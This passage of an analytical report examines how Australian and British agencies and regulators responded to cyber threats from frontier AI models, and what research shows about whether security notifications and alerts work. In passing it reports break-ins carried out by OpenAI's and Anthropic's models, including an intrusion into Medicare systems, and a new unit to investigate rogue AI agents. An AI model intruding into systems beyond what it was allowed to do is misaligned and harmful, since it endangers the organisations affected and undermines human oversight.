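In October, ASD told Australian organisations that it "is not a regulator", as Martin reported. Two regulators, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) and the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), took up its advice. APRA supervises banks, insurers and pension funds, and ASIC regulates companies and financial markets.

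In April, APRA (2026) wrote to the firms it supervises. Most of the letter reports what APRA found when it examined a group of large firms in late 2025, before the public had heard of Mythos Preview. It found that many boards relied too much on vendor presentations and that firms' patching schedules were often too slow for the threat. APRA added a paragraph about Mythos, cited ASD's advice in a footnote, and said it would pursue enforcement where appropriate. It would probably have sent much the same letter without ASD's warning.

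ASD's influence is easier to see in the letter ASIC (2026) published on 8 May. ASIC linked to ASD's note on frontier models and told firms to review how they manage patches, "considering challenges daily patching may present". A month earlier, ASD had told Australians to patch every day, and ASIC very probably got the idea from that advice. ASIC also told firms to present the letter to their boards. ASD's advice for technical staff therefore reached directors through a regulator about three months before ASD published its own guidance for directors.

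The letter may also affect what courts treat as reasonable care. ASIC pointed to its case against FIIG Securities, which had to pay A$2.5 million for cyber security failures. The judgment requires a firm's management of cyber risk to be "demonstrably effective" and proportionate to its size, nature and complexity. The law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth told clients to expect ASIC to hold them to that standard for AI-related risks too.

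The FIIG judgment came before the warnings, but they could affect the next one. If criminals steal a broker's client records in 2027 through a flaw the broker had left open for three months, ASIC can show the court its letter and the minutes of the meeting where the directors discussed it. The directors could not then say that nobody had told them the danger had grown. But neither ASIC's letter nor the June statement gives a number of days for fixing a flaw, so the court would still have to decide whether three months was too long.

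### What boards said had moved them

In May, ASIC's commissioner Simone Constant said financial firms' preparedness varied widely, according to Claims Journal's *Australia Regulator Calls for Urgent Cybersecurity Action to Counter Mythos* (2026). In June and July, APRA and ASIC held nine roundtables, with support from ASD, for more than 600 people from over 380 organisations. The regulators' *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026) reports that participants had seen boards take more interest in frontier AI. For many of them, the "crystallising moment" was Anthropic's blog post about Mythos.

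This is the most direct evidence available on what got boards' attention, and it points to a company's announcement. It should be treated with some caution, because the participants were speaking in front of their regulators, and APRA and ASIC did not say how many of them mentioned the blog post. ASD's notes may also have persuaded some directors that Anthropic's claims deserved their time. Still, any account that credits the agencies with the boards' new interest has to explain why participants named the company's announcement instead.

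The regulators' main finding was that the industry still had to turn awareness into action. In May, ASIC had told firms to act "now". In August, ASIC and APRA asked for evidence that firms had tested their backups and could fix serious flaws quickly enough, but they reported no figures on either. If they hold another round, they could ask the same 380 organisations how many days they took to fix a critical flaw in March 2026 and how many they take now.

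One practical result of the meetings was that larger firms arranged workshops for smaller ones. By late June APRA had also asked major lenders to share tools and insights with smaller rivals, according to Cyber Daily's *APRA instructs major lenders to share cyber insights* (2026). A small lender with two technicians would probably benefit more from an afternoon with a big bank's security team than from another warning.

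### British pledges and British money

In April the British security minister, Dan Jarvis, announced a Cyber Resilience Pledge for companies, Computer Weekly reported. Companies that sign will promise to make cyber security a board responsibility, join the NCSC's Early Warning service and require Cyber Essentials certificates from their suppliers. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Government steps up action to strengthen cyber defences* cites AISI's research on Mythos and GPT-5.5 as a reason to act. The new models gave the government a better argument for a request it was already making. Around the time of the NCSC's 2025 review, ministers had written to the leaders of all FTSE 350 companies, the largest on the London stock market. They asked for almost the same three things, DIGIT reported.

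The national Cyber Shield, which is newer, aims to have AI agents find and reduce weaknesses across the whole country. GCHQ, the NCSC's parent agency, drew up the plan, and the NCSC published details on 7 July, according to SecurityWeek. TechUK describes a five-year programme in which the NCSC supplies the central platform and data while companies build the defensive tools.

In the autumn Budget the Chancellor, John Healey, gave the Cyber Shield £60 million for its first phase. He also gave £70 million to a new National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre at the NCSC and £40 million to a unit that will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* reports that the vulnerability centre will help find weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

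Nobody can say how much of this money the public warnings produced, because ministers also hear from GCHQ in private. GCHQ described the danger, designed the programme and will help run it. That isn't improper, since the people who know most about a threat ought to propose what to do, but somebody outside GCHQ should check whether this is the best use of £130 million. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models probably did more than any agency's warning to bring about the unit for rogue agents.

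Before the Budget, a critic quoted by IT Brief UK complained that the Cyber Shield had no timeline or budget. The critic also cited the National Audit Office's finding that nearly a third of government IT is legacy technology, and that half of the vulnerable systems have no fully funded plan for repair. Healey's £60 million answers the complaint about the budget, but someone will still have to pay to replace the unsupported systems that AI agents find, such as payroll servers.

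### ASD's 4,400 "warnings"

When ASD released its annual report in October, an AFP story in The Straits Times reported that the agency had issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, an increase of 80%. These were private notifications, and most had no stated connection with AI. Alongside the minister's remarks about AI, however, the figure could be mistaken for a count of public warnings about AI.

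According to Martin, ASD sent more than 2,200 individual notifications and sent collective ones to more than 2,100 organisations. Together these account for nearly all of the 4,400, so the total seems to count each organisation that received a collective message. In May, ASD sent one alert about cPanel, software for managing websites, to 340 organisations, so a single flaw in a popular product can add hundreds to the count.

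The 80% rise to 4,400 does not match the Australian Signals Directorate's earlier figure. An 80% rise implies about 2,440 the year before (4,400 ÷ 1.8), but the *Annual Cyber Threat Report 2024–25* gives "more than 1,700". A rise from 1,700 to 4,400 would be about 159%, and rounding cannot explain a difference that large.

ASD has probably changed what it counts and recalculated the previous year to match. Perhaps the 1,700 covered only individual notifications, in which case these rose by about 29%, to 2,200, while collective ones almost tripled, from about 740 to 2,100. ASD could settle this by publishing both series. The 2024–25 report uses another measure as well, with around 11,000 notifications about technical traces of a possible break-in sent to about 2,160 organisations.

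How recipients responded matters more than how many notifications were sent. ASD's messages helped victims identify more than 360 incidents in 2025–26, about one for every 12 notifications. The rate was higher for the cPanel alert, with more than 60 confirmed incidents among 340 recipients, or about one in six. Some of the other 280 recipients may have received false alarms, never looked, or looked and not replied. ASD's published figures do not separate these groups.

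The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) reports that its notifications led to the discovery of 37% of incidents in its third-highest category in 2024–25. That category made up 8% of the year's 1,253 incidents, so ASD found about 37 serious break-ins that the victims had apparently missed. A general warning cannot do this, because it does not show a hospital that somebody is already inside its network.

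Notifications also draw on information that only an intelligence agency has, and more than 1,100 of the individual messages in 2025–26 used secret material that ASD had declassified for the purpose.

### Experiments with notifications

Some of ASD's recipients would have found the problem themselves, and its numbers include no comparison group to show how many. Researchers have solved this by choosing at random who gets a message.

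Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL software that encrypts much internet traffic, became public in April 2014. It let strangers read pieces of a server's memory, which could include passwords. Three weeks later, Durumeric and colleagues (*The Matter of Heartbleed*, 2014) looked up the operators of about 150,000 still-vulnerable machines. They emailed one randomly chosen group first and the rest later. After about eight days, operators had fixed 39.5% of the machines in the notified group and 26.8% of those in the group not yet emailed.

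Private emails about Heartbleed therefore produced about 127 extra repairs for every 1,000 vulnerable machines. The people who made these repairs had not acted during three weeks of front-page news, so the emails prompted some repairs that public alarm had not. But about two-thirds of the repairs in the notified group would have happened anyway, and without a control group the researchers could easily have attributed all of them to the emails.

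Later experiments tried to find out why so many people do nothing when warned. Li and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, varied the recipient and the text of the messages. Detailed messages sent directly to a network's listed contact worked best, ahead of those passed on by national response teams. Most recipients still took no action, and repeat messages made no difference.

One reason warnings can fail is that messages get lost. Stock and colleagues (2016), in *Hey, You Have a Problem*, sent 35,832 reports about vulnerable websites and could confirm that 2,064, or 5.8%, arrived. When a site's owner read the report, the chance of a repair was about 40%. Counting only the reports known to have arrived, about 2.3% of those sent would have led to a repair, so even a perfectly written message would have achieved little. OpenAI's email to a public mailbox about the Medicare intrusion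 had the same problem.

Who sends a warning and what it says is at stake also affect the response. Maass and colleagues (2021), in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, studied German website owners whose visitor-tracking settings broke data protection law. Of the owners who were notified, 56.6% fixed the setting, compared with 9.2% of those who were not. The rate was 76.3% for letters from a legal research group that stressed compliance with the law, and 33.9% for emails from computer scientists about privacy. Replacing a hospital's server is much harder than changing one setting, so a letter about legacy systems is unlikely to achieve 76%. The gap between 76% and 34% is more useful because both groups had the same repair to make.

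In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin and colleagues (2019) tested a harsher method on an internet provider's customers whose home devices were infected with Mirai, a program that makes devices take part in attacks. Emailing the customers had no observable effect compared with sending nothing. When the provider restricted their internet access until they dealt with the problem, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days.

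ASIC's letter has two of the features that worked: a sender with legal authority and a reminder of liability. It could not name a fault in any one firm's systems. The June statement had at most one such feature, a trusted sender.

### A service that knows whom to contact

The British NCSC's Early Warning service is meant to keep warnings from getting lost. Organisations sign up for free and register their internet addresses and a contact, so the NCSC knows whom to notify when one of those addresses appears in data about attacks.

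In its 2025 review, the NCSC counted 13,178 members and 316,343 alerts, according to HSToday. techUK reports that membership had grown by 52% a year later, which would bring it to about 20,000. The service notified 8,500 organisations of suspected compromises, according to ITPro. The NCSC also reports sending more than 50 million "events" in 12 months. This total isn't comparable with the number of alerts, because an event is presumably a single line of data and an alert is a message that may contain many.

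The warnings might plausibly have caused the growth in membership, because joining is free and takes a few minutes. Other events could also explain it. Ministers had asked the largest companies to join around the start of the period, and Jarvis asked again in April. The attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in August 2025, which halted its British production, will have frightened many boards by itself. The NCSC could separate these causes by publishing monthly membership figures. A jump in October 2025 would suggest that the ministers' letter had an effect, and a jump in late June 2026 would suggest that the Five Eyes statement did.

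A general warning reaches organisations the agency does not know about, so its best use may be to get them to sign up for a service that sends more specific warnings. Registering with such a service was not among the June statement's five practical actions, although ASIC did suggest subscribing to ASD's alerts.

### CISA's list of exploited flaws

CISA has tried something between a public warning and a notification. Since November 2021 it has kept a public catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be using, with a deadline for fixing each one. American civilian agencies must meet the deadlines, and everyone else may use the list as a guide.

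Bitsight, a company that scans networks from outside, found in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (2024) that organisations took a median of 174 days to fix flaws on CISA's list and 621 days to fix others. Not all of this large gap can be attributed to the list, because CISA lists flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Such flaws also attract headlines and urgent messages from suppliers, so many organisations would have fixed them faster than other flaws even without the list.

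Comparing organisations that face the same flaws is more reliable. Bitsight found that federal agencies, which have to obey CISA's deadlines, met them more often than other organisations. Part of the difference may come from the other help that CISA gives them. Overall, organisations missed the deadline for about 60% of listed flaws, at a time when most deadlines were two weeks or longer rather than three days.

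### Do repeated warnings wear people out?

Research has not clearly established whether false alarms make people stop believing later warnings, and most of it is about weather warnings.

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). People in counties with more false alarms were no less likely to say they took shelter, and they generally overestimated the warnings' accuracy. But in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter estimated that a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. Deaths are stronger evidence than survey answers, though places with many false alarms may differ in other ways. The effect of false alarms may be small, but research has not ruled it out.

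Tornado warnings also differ from warnings about AI. A tornado warning covers one area for less than an hour, obeying it means spending a few minutes in the basement, and afterwards everyone knows whether the tornado came. The June statement has no end date, obeying it costs money for years, and no event would show that it was a false alarm. Directors therefore cannot lose trust in it through false alarms, as people do with tornado sirens, but they can stop noticing it.

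The American colour-coded terrorism alerts are a closer match to warnings about AI. They began in 2002, and in nine years the national level never fell below yellow, which meant an "elevated" risk. In 2011 the Department of Homeland Security replaced them with bulletins that describe a particular threat and expire on a stated date.

Even so, the colours had at least one measurable effect. In *Using Terror Alert Levels to Estimate the Effect of Police on Crime*, Klick and Tabarrok (2005) found that crime in Washington fell by about 7% on high-alert days, which they attributed to extra police on the streets. An alert can work well even if the public ignores it, when some institution has to respond in a fixed way. CISA's deadlines also depend on a required institutional response.

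Agencies can also get more people to follow a warning by saying how likely the danger is. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had students play a game in which they decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference to whether the students followed the advice. Telling them the probability of frost made them more likely to follow it and improved their decisions. Students in a game may not act like companies spending real money, but the result supports those who wish the Five Eyes agencies had given a probability in June.

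Small organisations may lack the time to read warnings more than they lack trust in them. ASD published 108 alerts, advisories and other documents in 2024–25, about two a week. A clinic technician who comes in only on Fridays cannot read them all.

### Telling attackers, and blaming victims

A warning can also help attackers. Durumeric and colleagues found no evidence of large-scale attacks using Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, before it was announced, but strangers were scanning the internet for vulnerable servers within 22 hours of the announcement. OpenSSL's users had to know about the flaw to patch it, but the announcement put those who patched slowly at greater risk.

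This drawback applies more to technical alerts than to general warnings, since the June statement contained nothing attackers could use. The alerts about the hacking tool ARTEX fall in between. The FBI and the NCSC will have introduced some criminals to the tool by naming it, but other attackers were already using it, and defenders needed to know what to look for.

Warnings also shift blame. In November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, imagined leaders having to explain after a disaster "that we saw the warning signs", as Professional Security reported. Although he said "we", a warning protects the agency that gave it and makes a hospital that could not afford to follow it look negligent. The blame is sometimes fair, because most businesses could at least have asked their suppliers a few questions, yet the NCSC found in 2025 that only 14% of British businesses had reviewed the cyber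 risk from their immediate suppliers in the previous year, according to Slaughter and May.

It is much less fair to the clinic with the faulty booking page, which did not write the page, cannot see the missing check and has no right to change the code. Even if the clinic's director acts on every warning issued in 2026, the flaw will still be there.

### Duties for suppliers and developers

Only the firm that wrote the booking software can add the check. If 1,000 clinics use the software, one programmer could protect them all with an afternoon's work, as long as the update reaches them. A warning to the clinics would at best lead them to ask the firm for a fix. Where one supplier can remove a flaw for all its customers, a legal duty on the supplier makes more sense than advice to the customers.

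The NCSC has moved towards this view. According to techUK, the agency argued in its 2026 review that finding and patching flaws one at a time cannot keep pace with AI, and that technology should prevent whole classes of flaws. For example, a programming framework could block the release of any record until it had checked that the record belongs to the person requesting it, so programmers could not leave out the check by mistake.

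Customers rarely reward this kind of work because they cannot see it, which is the usual argument for making it compulsory. From December 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, is due to require most makers of digital products to design them securely and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. In Britain, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would bring new sectors under regulation.

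Advice to the public also cannot make AI developers report intrusions promptly. After OpenAI discovered the Medicare intrusion, it took 30 days to tell Services Australia, and no warning to Australian businesses would have shortened that delay. A legal duty to report within a day would have given the agency 29 more days to look for damage.

Duties have limits, however. The European act's main requirements take effect more than three years after its adoption, while the agencies think in months. Volunteers write much of the world's open-source software, and a fine would not have helped the PHP Foundation repair its flaw sooner. A supplier cannot stop a clinic from choosing a weak password. And a duty on American AI companies does not bind ARTEX's creators or a laboratory that has already published its model's parameters.

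Organisations can fail to carry out a legal duty, just as they can ignore advice. Since July 2022, Australian government departments have had to reach the second maturity level of the Essential Eight, set by the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD). In 2025 only 22% of federal bodies had done so, up from 15% the year before, iTnews reports. The figures come from a survey that ASD (2026) published in February, two months before its first note on frontier models. The next edition will show whether the share rose faster in the year of the warnings, though another letter will not be enough for departments that lack the money to replace legacy systems.

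Funding for a specific step may help the smallest organisations most. In November the British cyber minister, Baroness Lloyd, announced a £2.4 million fund that takes 75% off the price of a small firm's first Cyber Essentials certificate, according to techUK. The fund is 4% of what the Cyber Shield received. The NCSC will know which firms took up the offer, and it could check a year later whether they suffered fewer break-ins than firms that applied after the money ran out.
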